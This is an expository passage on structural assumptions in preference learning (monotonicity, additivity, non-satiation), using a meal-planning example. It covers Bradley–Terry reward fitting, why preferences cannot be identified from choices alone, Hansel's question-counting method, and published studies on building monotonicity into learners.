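# Monotonicity, additivity and other structural assumptions in preference learning: what they save and how they fail

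## What a preference learner has to find out

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that estimates what people want from the choices they make. Developers of large language models use it to turn human judgements of pairs of answers into a training signal. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes another use, a model of travellers' route preferences that was built from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

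A preference learner cannot ask about everything a person might want, because even a small domain contains thousands of possibilities and a person will answer only some dozens of questions, perhaps a few hundred. The designer therefore makes structural assumptions, which are restrictions on the shape of a person's preferences that are fixed before any questions are asked. For example, the designer might assume that more of each good thing is better, or that the values of separate goods add up. Such an assumption greatly reduces the number of questions needed, but if it is false, the learner can make mistakes that cannot be detected from the answers.

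### Outcomes, utility and queries

Suppose an assistant plans a week of dinners for one user. An outcome is anything the user can prefer or not, which here is a weekly plan. Attributes are the measured features that describe an outcome. This assistant uses five: portion size, protein, variety, money saved and time saved. Each has four levels, from 1 (low) to 4 (high). The designer chose "money saved" rather than "cost" so that higher levels are meant to be better on every scale, which already partly assumes that the user prefers more of each attribute.

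A user's utility function gives each plan a number, so that of any two plans the one the user prefers has the higher number. The assistant never observes this function. Instead, it is trained to increase another number, called the reward. In preference learning, the reward is an estimate of the user's utility. Because the two can differ, researchers call the reward that a system actually optimises its proxy reward.

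The learner gets its evidence from queries, which are questions put to the person, usually about which of two outcomes he or she prefers. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also list rankings, corrections, numerical scores and free text, but they treat the comparison of two as the standard case. It is popular partly because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their running example, someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One language model replies "Jacob Zuma", and another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a current source. The annotator prefers the second reply, and the learner gets only that preference from the exchange.

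With five attributes of four levels each, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 possible plans and 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776 possible pairs. The learner doesn't need to ask about every pair, because if the user prefers A to B and B to C, it can infer that the user prefers A to C. But the plans can be ranked in 1,024! (1,024 × 1,023 × ... × 1) different orders, and one yes/no answer can at best halve the number of orders still possible. Identifying a single order therefore takes at least log₂(1,024!) answers, or about 8,800. At ten seconds an answer, that would take about 24 hours without a break, assuming the user never makes a mistake or changes their mind. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, start from the same count and conclude that it may be impractical whenever the answers come from people.

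### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Real users do slip, so most learners treat an answer as a matter of probability. The usual model dates from 1952 and carries the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Write u(A) for the utility of plan A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(u(B) − u(A))).

Suppose u(A) is 2 and u(B) is 1. Then u(B) − u(A) is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the user picks A with probability 1/1.37, or 73 per cent. If u(A) were 3 higher than u(B), the probability would be 95 per cent, and if they were equal, it would be 50 per cent.

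The learner infers utilities from the user's answers. If the user chooses between A and B twenty times and picks A fifteen times, the utility gap between A and B that makes this record most probable is ln(15/5), about 1.1. With many different pairs, the learner likewise searches for the set of utilities that makes all the recorded answers together most probable. The formula uses only the gaps between utilities, so the zero point is arbitrary, and adding 100 to every plan's utility would not change any prediction.

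In language-model training, the reward is often a weighted sum of features. Liu and colleagues show that fitting it then reduces to ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. There can be many of these, with 4,096 per answer for the model LLaMA 7B, compared with the meal planner's five. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a reward fitted to predict comparisons accurately is then used to train a system that searches for high scores, and a reward good enough for the first purpose may give poor results in the second.

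### Why answers alone settle nothing

The formula does not limit the utility of a plan that never appeared in a query. A hundred queries can involve at most 200 of the 1,024 plans, so any utilities assigned to the remaining 824 or more fit the record equally well.

Even when the user has chosen from a pair, the choice may not show a strict preference. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017), an experimenter, Alice, offers pairs of options to a subject, Bob, who must take exactly one from each. If Bob takes x, Alice learns that he finds x at least as good as y, but not that he finds it better, because he would have had to take something even if he were indifferent. Chambers and colleagues therefore remark that "complete indifference rationalizes any observed behavior". Allowing for error does not solve this by itself. In their statistical version,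 Bob takes the option he prefers more than half the time, but the model doesn't specify what he does when he is indifferent, so complete indifference still fits any data. Bradley–Terry avoids this only by assuming that an indifferent person picks each option half the time. Alice has to restrict the preferences she will consider, and Chambers and colleagues prove that her estimates then converge on Bob's true preference under a condition (local strictness) that rules out complete indifference.

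There is a deeper gap between what people want and what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward, which represents what they want, and a planner, which turns it into actions, biases included. They show that even perfect knowledge of the person's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward, because any reward can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always outputs the observed behaviour.

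Suppose a user orders a large lasagne every Friday. The user may like large lasagnes, but the record fits equally well with a user who wants nothing and orders out of habit, one who wants only to place exactly these orders, or one who wants to avoid exactly these orders and always fails. In any sensible explanation, reversing both the user's wants and the planner that turns them into actions also leaves the behaviour unchanged. The same is true of answers to queries. If a user's true utilities are −u, and the user tends to pick the worse option according to Bradley–Terry with its sign flipped, the two minus signs cancel, and every answer has the same probability as it would for a user with utilities u who follows the usual formula. Bradley–Terry therefore assumes that people mostly choose what they prefer, and no number of answers could have established this.

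A learner that prefers simple explanations may still choose an absurd one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that the absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible, since a few instructions can build each of them from the behaviour itself. They conjecture, with qualitative arguments, that a sensible explanation is longer, because it has to record how strong each bias is and why, for example, an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Whether or not that conjecture holds, a reward and its exact opposite are about equally simple, at least in any programming language that can express a double negation briefly. People do infer one another's wants fairly reliably. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared "normative assumptions",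 which are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as a reasonable action, and which people did not get from observation alone.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) examine how much a learner has to assume. They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that allows only for random error cannot tell whether the student wanted to finish earlier or later, and one with the wrong theory of the error might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data with a neural network, which required two assumptions. The first was that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks, but this does not rule out the reversed reward. They therefore also assumed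 either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. In simulated navigation tasks, learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network's inaccuracy reduced performance by far more than this gain.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly picks among options and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the picks. Suppose the user registers a good dinner as good 80 per cent of the time and a bad one as good 10 per cent of the time. A dish that is good on half the evenings will then seem good on 45 per cent of them, and this user will behave exactly like an unbiased one whose dish is good on 45 per cent. If every dish shifts in this way, no analysis of the picks can tell the two users apart better than guessing. Intervening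 can help, because if the observer arranges a long enough run of bad results, an unbiased user will abandon the dish, while a user with confirmation bias, who explains away whatever contradicts a firm belief, will keep ordering it. This test works for biases that depend on belief but can fail for fixed ones. For example, a user who never mistakes a bad dinner for a good one will see a run of bad dinners just as an unbiased user would.

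A false assumption can go unnoticed even when the user makes no mistakes. Economists who infer rewards from sequences of choices often assume that they know the reward of one reference action in every situation, because choice frequencies determine only differences between actions. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model can reproduce the observed behaviour perfectly and still predict the wrong behaviour once conditions change. For example, a learned reward might add a bonus when the user cooks extra and fills the freezer, then subtract an equivalent amount the next day. It explains the user's habits as well as the true reward does. But when the freezer starts to fail, it still adds the bonus for cooking extra, so its predictions become wrong. Good fit is therefore weak evidence that an assumption was right, so testing the assumption requires observations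 from conditions that the fit did not cover.

### Three assumptions about shape

Despite these drawbacks, structural assumptions can greatly reduce the number of questions a learner has to ask. Jamieson and Nowak give the example of an optician, who finds one prescription among millions with a handful of "better or worse?" questions by knowing how prescriptions relate to one another. They assume that each outcome is a point in a low-dimensional space and that a person prefers whichever outcome is nearer to some ideal point. For 1,024 outcomes scattered in five dimensions, their formula gives roughly 2⁸⁸ possible rankings, so the minimum number of answers needed falls from about 8,800 to about 88. The learner has to choose its questions well, though, because if it drew pairs at random, it would still have to ask about almost all of them.

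The assumptions that designers reach for most often are monotonicity, additivity and non-satiation. Monotonicity means that raising one attribute, with the others unchanged, never makes an outcome worse. Additivity means that utility is a sum of separate contributions, one from each attribute:

u(plan) = f₁(portion) + f₂(protein) + f₃(variety) + f₄(money saved) + f₅(time saved).

Non-satiation means that more always adds something, so there is no satiation point beyond which more adds nothing or does harm. The table gives three possible versions of f₁, the contribution of portion size, all compatible with additivity.

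| Contribution at levels 1, 2, 3, 4 | Monotone in portion size? | Non-satiated in portion size? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 3, 4 | yes | yes |
| 0, 2, 3, 3 | yes | no |
| 0, 2, 3, 1 | no | no |

The bottom row describes a user who dislikes an overfull plate. Utility is still a sum, but it falls when the portion goes from level 3 to level 4, so a function can be additive without being monotone. The middle row shows that monotonicity is a weaker assumption about quantity than non-satiation, because it allows utility to plateau.

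A function can also be monotone without being additive. For example, a user might score a plan by the lower of its portion level and its protein level. Raising either level never lowers the score. But raising protein from 1 to 4 adds nothing when the portion level is 1, and adds three points when it is 4. An additive function would give the same gain in both cases. Rescaling the scores doesn't make the function additive, because the user is indifferent to the extra protein in the first case and wants it in the second.

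### The designer's decisions, in order

The assistant's designer first has to choose which assumptions to make, and can choose separately for each attribute. Monotonicity is safer to assume for money saved than for portion size. The designer then builds the assumption in, either as a hard rule that every fitted reward must obey or as a soft bias that enough contrary answers can overcome. Some queries should then be used to test it. A natural test is a dominance pair, in which one plan is at least as high as the other on every attribute and higher on at least one. A user who picks the lower plan gives evidence against monotonicity. Testing before release is not enough, because an assistant that optimises its reward will drift towards plans that few queries covered, such as the one with every attribute at level 4, and somebody has to monitor how users respond to those plans. If the assumption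 turns out to be false, the designer needs a weaker one, for instance that the reward may fall at large portions but must still rise with money saved.

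## Assuming that more is better

Designers often assume monotonicity first, because for some attributes it hardly seems to need checking. Few users would object to saving more money on an otherwise identical week of dinners. If the assumption holds, the learner can deduce many answers without asking. But the number of remaining questions grows quickly with the number of attributes, and with more than a handful of attributes it is usually more than a person will answer.

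### One answer settles many others

Suppose for now that each of the meal planner's five attributes is either low or high, which gives 2⁵ = 32 plans, and that the assistant asks whether the user would accept a given plan. If the user accepts the plan in which only protein and variety are high, then under monotonicity the user also accepts every other plan in which those two are high. There are 2³ = 8 such plans, including the one asked about, so one answer settles eight. If the user rejects the plan instead, the answer settles four: that plan, the two in which only protein or only variety is high, and the one in which everything is low.

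Questions about plans in the middle of the range tend to be the most useful. If the assistant asks about the plan that is high on everything, a rejection would settle all 32 plans, but the user will probably accept, which settles only that plan.

The answer to one comparison can likewise settle others. With the original four levels per attribute, one plan dominates the other in 98,976 of the 523,776 pairs, or 19 per cent, so the learner doesn't need to ask about those. Suppose the user prefers plan A, with levels 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, to plan B, with levels 2, 3, 2, 3, 2. Any plan at least as high as A on every attribute must then be better than any plan no higher than B on any attribute. There are 72 plans of each kind, which makes 5,184 pairs. The learner could already rank 4,096 of these by dominance, so the answer settles 1,088 new pairs, including the one in the question.

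### Counting the questions

The accept-or-reject version is simple enough to count exactly. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, rules that label each of the 32 plans "accept" or "reject", and only 7,581 of them are monotone. Counts of monotone rules are called Dedekind numbers, which Richard Dedekind defined in 1897. Mathematicians know their exact values only up to nine attributes.

Distinguishing 7,581 rules takes at least 13 answers, since each answer at best halves the possibilities. Some users require more, such as one who accepts a plan exactly when at least three attributes are high. Ten plans have exactly three high attributes, and ten have exactly two. Changing the label of any one of these plans would produce another monotone rule, so the learner can't deduce that label from the other 31 and has to ask about all twenty plans.

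In 1966 Georges Hansel found a method that never needs more than twenty questions for five attributes, whatever the user's rule. It sorts the plans into chains, in which each plan has one more high attribute than the plan before it. With only three attributes, the chains could be as follows (each entry lists the attributes that are high):

- none → portion → portion and protein → all three
- protein → protein and variety
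- variety → portion and variety

The learner starts with the short chains, which take at most four questions. After that, at most two plans in the long chain are still open. For example, the long chain goes from "none" to "portion" to "portion and protein". Raising protein before portion size would instead lead through the plan with only protein high, which is in a short chain, so the learner already knows its label. If the user accepts that plan, they also accept "portion and protein", and if they reject it, they also reject "none". The learner therefore knows the label of one of the three plans. The same reasoning works for any three consecutive plans in the long chain. Known rejections are always at the bottom of a chain and known acceptances at the top, so the open plans are consecutive, and there can't be three of them.

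Eight plans therefore take at most 4 + 2 = 6 questions. Hansel showed how to build chains with this property for any number of attributes. Five attributes give ten chains, with at most two questions in each. For n attributes the limit is

C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) + C(n, ⌊n/2⌋ + 1),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attributes out of n, and ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down.

| Yes/no attributes | Plans | Monotone rules | Most questions with Hansel's method |
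|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 20 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 168 | 10 |
| 5 | 32 | 7,581 | 20 |
| 6 | 64 | 7,828,354 | 35 |
| 7 | 128 | 2,414,682,040,998 | 70 |

No method can guarantee fewer questions, because for any n there is a user who, like the one who wants at least three high attributes, forces the learner to ask that many. Monotonicity removes a vast number of rules but a much smaller share of the questions. With twenty attributes, the learner may still need to ask 352,716 questions to classify 1,048,576 plans. Finer scales are no easier. In the planner's original version, with four levels per attribute, a user who accepts any plan whose levels add up to at least 13 forces the learner to ask about at least 310 of the 1,024 plans.

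*Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (Ersek Uyanık, 2023) applies Hansel's method to a model that sorts options into good and bad. Each criterion has a cut-off, and an option is good if the criteria whose cut-offs it reaches form a "sufficient coalition". Sufficiency is monotone because adding a criterion to a sufficient coalition cannot make it insufficient. The learner finds each cut-off by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, which takes about seven questions on a 100-level scale.

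Hansel's guarantee covers the worst case, but many users need far fewer questions. For example, a user who cares only about protein accepts the plan with only protein high and rejects the plan with everything except protein high, and those two answers settle all 32 plans. Ersek Uyanık also looked for the order that needs the fewest questions on average, and found optimal orders for up to four criteria. Another algorithm in the dissertation is not optimal but can use what the person already knows about the relative importance of the criteria. Ersek Uyanık still regards the number and difficulty of the questions as the main obstacle to using these methods for real decisions.

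### Where the saving runs out

These counts assume that the user never makes a mistake. When answers are noisy, the learner has to average over many of them, and the number of attributes matters even more. In *Isotonic regression in general dimensions*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2017) study a learner that receives n noisy scores, instead of comparisons, and fits the increasing function closest to them. With one attribute, the average squared error shrinks like n^(−2/3), so halving it takes about 2.8 times as much data. With d ≥ 2 attributes, the worst-case error shrinks like n^(−1/d), apart from logarithmic factors, and they prove that no other method can improve on this rate.

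Halving the squared error therefore takes 2^d times as much data, which is four times for two attributes, 32 times for five and 1,024 times for ten. A planner with five attributes that has collected 100 scores would need about 3,200. Halving the typical error itself means cutting the squared error to a quarter, which with five attributes takes 4^5 = 1,024 times as much data.

Han and colleagues attribute the slow rate to large sets of outcomes in which none dominates another. The longest chain among the planner's 1,024 plans, from every attribute at level 1 to every attribute at level 4, contains only 16 plans. But 155 plans have levels that add up to 12, and monotonicity alone can't rank any of these above another, because a plan that is higher on one attribute must be lower on another.

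Because a monotone fit is flexible, it can be much less accurate than a simpler estimate when the truth is simple. If a user is indifferent between all outcomes, a plain average of the scores is the right estimate, and its squared error halves when the data double. The monotone fit partly follows the noise, and its squared error falls no faster than n^(−2/d), so with five attributes, halving it takes at least about 5.7 times as much data. Assuming more structure can remove most of this problem. If utility is also a sum of increasing functions, one for each attribute, the error falls at the one-attribute rate of n^(−2/3), multiplied by a constant that depends on d.

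A designer who doesn't want to assume that scores are additive can instead assume that only a few attributes matter much. *Influence as soft sparsity* (Biau, 2026) studies scores between 0 and 1 that depend on yes/no attributes. An attribute's influence is the average score when it is present minus the average score when it is absent. Total influence is 1 if one attribute alone determines the score, and of the order of √d if a plan needs a majority of its d attributes to succeed. When total influence is at most K, Biau's estimator has a squared error of at most a constant times K/√(log n) after n answers, almost regardless of how many attributes there are. The learner doesn't need to know in advance which attributes matter. But the guarantee improves very slowly with data, because halving the bound takes n⁴ answers instead of n, for example 100 million instead of 100. The assumption is therefore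 more useful for handling many irrelevant attributes than for getting precise estimates.

Even finding the best outcome, without learning the whole utility function, can be infeasible when the learner knows only that utilities are monotone. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* for a case where two people each accept or reject every outcome and the learner has to find an outcome that as many of them as possible accept. Any procedure that finds an exact optimum with probability at least 2/3 for every pair with monotone utilities must, in the worst case, obtain a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of attributes. A yes/no answer provides at most one bit, so the number of yes/no questions grows exponentially too. The paper uses this result to justify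 assuming linear utilities in its study of heart transplants.

The theorem covers the hardest pair of users and requires an exact optimum, so an approximate answer for typical users could take much less work. Its outcomes are also all lists of non-negative numbers whose squares add up to 1, such as (0.6, 0.8), so an outcome that is higher on one attribute must be lower on another. Since no outcome dominates another, any set of accepted outcomes is compatible with monotonicity.

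Many real choices involve trade-offs. Usually no single meal plan offers the most protein, the most variety and the greatest savings, so the user has to give up some of one to get more of another. Designers often discard every dominated option before asking the user anything, which also removes the pairs that could show that the monotonicity assumption is false. Monotonicity alone can't rank any two of the remaining options. It can still extend the user's answers through hypothetical plans that aren't on the list, but the learner has to get the trade-offs from the user.

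### What the assumption buys in the limit

Even a learner that could ask an unlimited number of questions would need to assume some structure, and monotonicity is enough. In an example from Chambers and colleagues, an experimenter, Alice, tries to learn Bob's preferences over amounts between 0 and 1 from his choices. Bob always prefers the larger amount. Suppose the smallest amount Alice has offered is 0.01. Bob's choices are then consistent with a utility function that equals 1 at the amount 0, falls steeply to 0 at 0.005, and rises slowly back to 1 at the amount 1. If Alice later offers smaller amounts, but never exactly 0, she can move the dip closer to 0 and the function will fit again. However long she continues, she can keep choosing functions that give the amount 0 the same utility as the amount 1.

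*Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) proves that, for any continuous preference Bob might have, Alice can fit all his choices perfectly at every stage and still get ever closer to concluding that he is indifferent between all options. Her fitted preferences become increasingly wrong about the pairs she has not asked about. This can happen even though a complete record of Bob's preferences over the infinitely many options in her questions would identify his preference exactly.

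A condition called local strictness prevents this. A preference is locally strict if, whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options x′ and y′, arbitrarily close to x and y, such that x′ is strictly better than y′. This means that a small change can always break a tie. A user who cared only about portion size and was indifferent between all portions from 250 to 300 grams would violate the condition, because no small change to a 275-gram portion would matter to them.

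Local strictness isn't enough, since the functions with a dip near 0 all satisfy it. The set of preferences that Alice considers must also be closed, meaning that a sequence of preferences in the set cannot converge to one outside it. The functions with a dip fail this condition because the preference they approach is not locally strict. Chambers and colleagues show that requiring more of every good to be strictly better, together with a weak form of transitivity, guarantees both conditions for bundles of goods. Requiring more to be better also rules out the dip directly, because utility cannot fall as the amount rises.

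Under strict monotonicity, any sequence of continuous preferences that fits Bob's choices converges to his true preference, provided that Alice's options eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible option and she asks about every pair of them. The proof uses the same deduction as the meal planner. If Bob strictly prefers x to y, Alice will eventually ask him to choose between an option slightly worse than x and one slightly better than y, and his answer will show that he prefers x to y.

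Strict monotonicity requires that raising all the attributes together always improves the outcome, so a user who has had enough of everything would violate it. This is a stronger assumption than the meal planner's, under which utility may stay level as an attribute rises. Chambers and colleagues also show that the weaker form is sufficient if the experiment records Bob's ties as well as his choices. Both forms require an agreed direction of improvement. Chambers and colleagues give the example of allocating school places, where monotonicity would require all families to rank the schools in the same order.

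Alice may not know whether Bob's preferences are monotone. Chambers and colleagues prove that, as she asks more questions, either his choices rule out every strictly monotone preference after a finite number of questions, or the strictly monotone preferences that still fit converge to a single one. A false assumption of strict monotonicity can therefore survive indefinitely only if Bob's choices are exactly those of someone whose preferences are strictly monotone. However, the theorem doesn't limit how many questions it may take to reveal a violation, and it assumes that Bob makes no mistakes.

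If Bob usually, but not always, picks the option he prefers, Alice can choose the preference that contradicts the fewest of his answers, and her estimate will still converge to his true preference. Chambers and colleagues bound the speed of convergence only for sets of preferences of limited richness. The set of all monotone preferences over two or more goods is too rich for that bound, because it allows any pattern of answers to questions about options that do not dominate one another. If Alice assumes only monotonicity, she therefore cannot use this bound to work out how many answers she needs.

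Recovering a utility function is harder than recovering a preference, because many functions produce the same ranking. If u describes Bob's preference, so do u/2, u/3 and so on, but this sequence approaches a function that rates everything equally. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) studies choices between payments that depend on uncertain events, where it is natural to assume that a person prefers the option that pays more in every event. It shows that in several standard models of such choices, an experiment that recovers the preference also recovers the utility function.

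### Building the assumption in

A designer can add monotonicity to a learner as extra data, as a starting guess or as a rule. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) tested the first two in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*. Their learner uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates each option's utility and how uncertain that estimate is. After each answer, it updates the estimates and shows a new option, favouring those likely to beat the best so far.

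The extra data are "virtual comparisons", which the user never sees. Whenever the learner shows the user an option, it also records that the option is worse than an imaginary one with the best value on every attribute and better than one with the worst value on every attribute. These comparisons push the estimates to increase with each attribute, but don't force them to rise at every step between the extremes.

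Before receiving any answers, the learner uses a linear prior mean, under which utility rises linearly with each attribute and all attributes matter equally. Answers can later move the estimates away from this prior.

Zintgraf and colleagues tested both ideas on simulated users with five objectives, running each type of query 100 times. Each user's utility was a weighted sum of randomly chosen increasing curves, some with several steps, and the answers contained a little noise. At first, the linear prior helped the learner find good options much faster. But if it stayed in place throughout, the learner eventually did worse than one that started with no prior, because assuming a straight line made the curves harder to learn. Virtual comparisons did not cause this problem, and the best combination used them throughout but dropped the linear prior after the first five queries.

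All these simulated users had monotone preferences by construction, so the experiment measures only how much the assumption helps when it is true. The harm when it is false could be considerable. If the assistant shows the user who dislikes an overfull plate a plan with portion size at level 3 and everything else at level 4, the learner would record that this user prefers the same plan with portion size at level 4, when the user actually prefers level 3. Real answers could eventually outweigh the invented one, but only if the assistant asks about large portions.

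Zintgraf and colleagues also tried their system with the city of Amsterdam, which needed to choose traffic signal settings for one of its busiest areas. A simulator produced results for 256 settings on 11 objectives, such as delays and queue lengths in different directions. Discarding dominated settings left 75, so monotonicity removed 71 per cent of the options before anyone answered a question. Two municipal experts then searched the rest. They needed 22 and 20 queries when comparing two settings at a time, and 8 and 12 when adding each new setting to a ranked list. Both preferred ranking, which led them to the same setting, while pairwise comparison led them to different ones. The trial shows that people can use the system, but it included only two experts and had no measure of their true utilities, so it doesn't show that the system found the best setting.

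Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, apply monotonicity one step earlier, to learning the attributes themselves. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee and its owner wants it to stay away from a laptop, but the robot doesn't yet have an attribute for closeness to the laptop. The owner teaches it one by placing the arm directly above the laptop and moving it steadily outwards. The researchers call this movement a feature trace. The owner only has to make sure that the attribute never rises along the way, without putting a number on any position.

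If the robot records the positions s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, each should have at least as high a value as all the later ones, so one trace gives n(n + 1)/2 ordered pairs. A trace of average length in these experiments had 31 positions, which gives 465 pairs. The robot trains a neural network on them with the Bradley–Terry formula, as if the owner had compared the positions one pair at a time. It also trains the network to give all traces the same high value at the start and the same low value at the end, unless the owner specifies otherwise. The 465 pairs give less information than 465 separate answers would, because the 30 comparisons between neighbouring positions imply all the others. If the owner's hand strays, many pairs are also wrong at once.

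Bobu and colleagues had an expert teach six attributes using a real robot arm, then checked the learned attributes at 10,000 positions, many far from any trace. Four traces were enough for a good estimate of simple attributes such as height above the table. A more complicated attribute, which also penalised passing between two objects, needed more. They then asked 12 people with technical backgrounds to teach three attributes in a simulator, using ten traces for each. The errors from this teaching were much closer to the expert's than to those of an untrained network.

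How much feature traces improved the final reward depended on how many attributes the robot had to learn from them. When it lacked only one attribute, feature traces gave more accurate rewards than a neural network that learned the whole reward from full demonstrations. This held even when the traces came from novices using a simulator and the network's demonstrations came from an expert using the real robot. When the robot had to learn every attribute, the expert's traces still gave better rewards than the network in tasks that combined two or three attributes, but the novices' traces gave no reliable advantage. Bobu and colleagues suspect that this was partly because participants had to move a three-dimensional arm with a mouse in the simulator. The result also suggests that small errors in several learned attributes can add up until the structure no longer helps.

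The simplest way to enforce monotonicity is to constrain the signs of the weights. If the reward is a weighted sum of attributes, the designer forbids negative weights, as Zilberstein and colleagues do. In a neural network, non-negative weights and increasing activation functions are enough to ensure that the output never falls when an input rises. If only some attributes are monotone, the designer can restrict only the paths from those inputs.

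Contrary evidence can outweigh a prior or a virtual comparison, but not a rule of this kind. Suppose the contributions of portion size at levels 1 to 4 are really 0, 2, 3 and 1, and the learner receives equally many noisy scores for each level. The closest non-decreasing fit replaces the last two values with their average, giving 0, 2, 2 and 2. However much data it receives, the assistant will conclude that the user is indifferent between levels 2, 3 and 4, and will serve the overfull plate as readily as the ideal one.

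### Another property called monotonicity

Researchers also use "monotonicity" to mean that training on a comparison in which an annotator preferred answer y to answer z raises the learner's score for y. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) tested this on six versions of the language model Llama, using direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward. They recorded the scores of the preferred and rejected answers before and after each training step, and found that either score could rise or fall.

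A learner with one attribute shows how this can happen. Suppose it scores an answer by multiplying its length by a weight, currently 1. The preferred answer has length 1 and the rejected answer has length 2, so their scores are 1 and 2. The learner then lowers the weight to 0.9, and the scores become 0.9 and 1.8. The preferred answer's score has fallen, but the rejected answer's score has fallen further, so the learner now fits the annotator's choice better.

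Bareilles and colleagues prove a general version of this for a broad class of methods that includes Bradley–Terry and direct preference optimisation. If the learner is already at a well-defined optimum, adding a comparison with a very small weight never reduces the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's. They call this local pairwise monotonicity. It does not guarantee that the preferred answer's own score or probability will rise. In a language model, both answers can become less likely while a third answer, which no annotator has compared with them, becomes more likely.

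Neither kind of monotonicity implies the other. The learner in the example responds to each comparison in the right direction, but its weight could still become negative, and it would then score longer answers lower. A sign constraint would prevent that, but the preferred answer's score would still fall from 1 to 0.9.

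## Assuming that the parts add up

Monotonicity leaves most of the meal planner's pairs undecided. In 81 per cent of them each plan is higher than the other on something, and to rank those the learner has to know how much of one attribute the user would give up for another. Additivity makes these trade-offs learnable from a modest number of answers. For n attributes, the sum is

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ),

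where xᵢ is the level of attribute i in outcome x, and uᵢ is that attribute's contribution. The stricter linear form assumes that each contribution is proportional to the level:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

### What the sum saves

If the plan with every attribute at level 1 is given a utility of zero, a planner that assumes nothing has 1,023 other utilities to learn. Under additivity, it needs only the increments, the amounts that each step up a scale adds to the utility. Each of the five attributes has three steps (1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4), so there are 15 increments to learn. The linear form makes the three steps on each scale equal, which leaves five numbers to learn.

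| Assumption | Numbers to learn, 5 attributes | Numbers to learn, 10 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |
| Additive | 15 | 30 |
| Linear | 5 | 10 |

Additivity also lets the learner infer more from each answer. Suppose two plans agree on variety, money and time, and the user prefers the one with portion level 3 and protein level 2 to the one with portion level 2 and protein level 3. The shared contributions cancel when the two sums are compared, so the same preference must hold for all 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 settings of the other three attributes. Monotonicity alone would allow the preference to change from one setting to another.

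The linear form also restricts the shape of each contribution. It rules out all three versions of portion size considered earlier, because their steps are unequal. A linear contribution with a positive weight rises at the same rate at every level. A designer who chooses one therefore also assumes monotonicity and non-satiation for that attribute, perhaps without meaning to.

### When a sum is justified

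The classic justification for a sum is additive independence, a condition on preferences between gambles. It holds when a user cares only about the chances of each attribute's levels, not about which levels occur together. Suppose the assistant tosses a coin to choose next week's menu. Under the first scheme, heads brings large portions with plenty of protein, and tails brings small portions with little. Under the second, heads brings large portions with little protein, and tails brings small portions with plenty. Each attribute has a 50 per cent chance of being high under either scheme, so a user whose preferences satisfy additive independence is indifferent between the two schemes.

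Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility*, state the result that connects this condition to the formula: a person's utility can take the form of a sum if and only if the attributes are additively independent. One direction is simple, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, and each of those depends only on one attribute's chances. For the other direction, write u(high, low) for the utility of a large portion with little protein, and so on. Indifference between the two coin tosses means that

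u(high, high) + u(low, low) = u(high, low) + u(low, high),

and rearranging gives

u(high, high) − u(low, high) = u(high, low) − u(low, low).

A larger portion therefore adds the same amount whether protein is high or low.

Bacchus and Grove give an example in which additivity fails. A person assigns utility 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy and 0 to being neither. A gamble that makes all four equally likely has an expected utility of 2, and a gamble with a half chance of both and a half chance of neither has 2.5, so the person prefers the second. Health and wealth each have a 50 per cent chance in both gambles, so if utility were a sum of separate values for health and wealth, the expected utility would be the same for both. No such sum can represent this person's preferences.

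The same person does satisfy a weaker condition, utility independence, because they prefer a better chance of health whatever their wealth. It is easy to mistake this for additivity, which fails here because health adds 4 to the person's utility when they are wealthy and only 2 when they are poor.

A ranking of the four sure outcomes would not expose the problem either. A sum that gives health 2 points and wealth 1 puts them in the right order, with totals of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The false sum does no harm to a system that only chooses among sure outcomes, but it can mislead one that must choose under uncertainty. Noisy answers contain more information than a ranking. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this person would choose "both" over "only wealthy" 98 per cent of the time and "only healthy" over "neither" 88 per cent of the time, whereas a sum would make the two figures equal.

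### Asking about one attribute at a time

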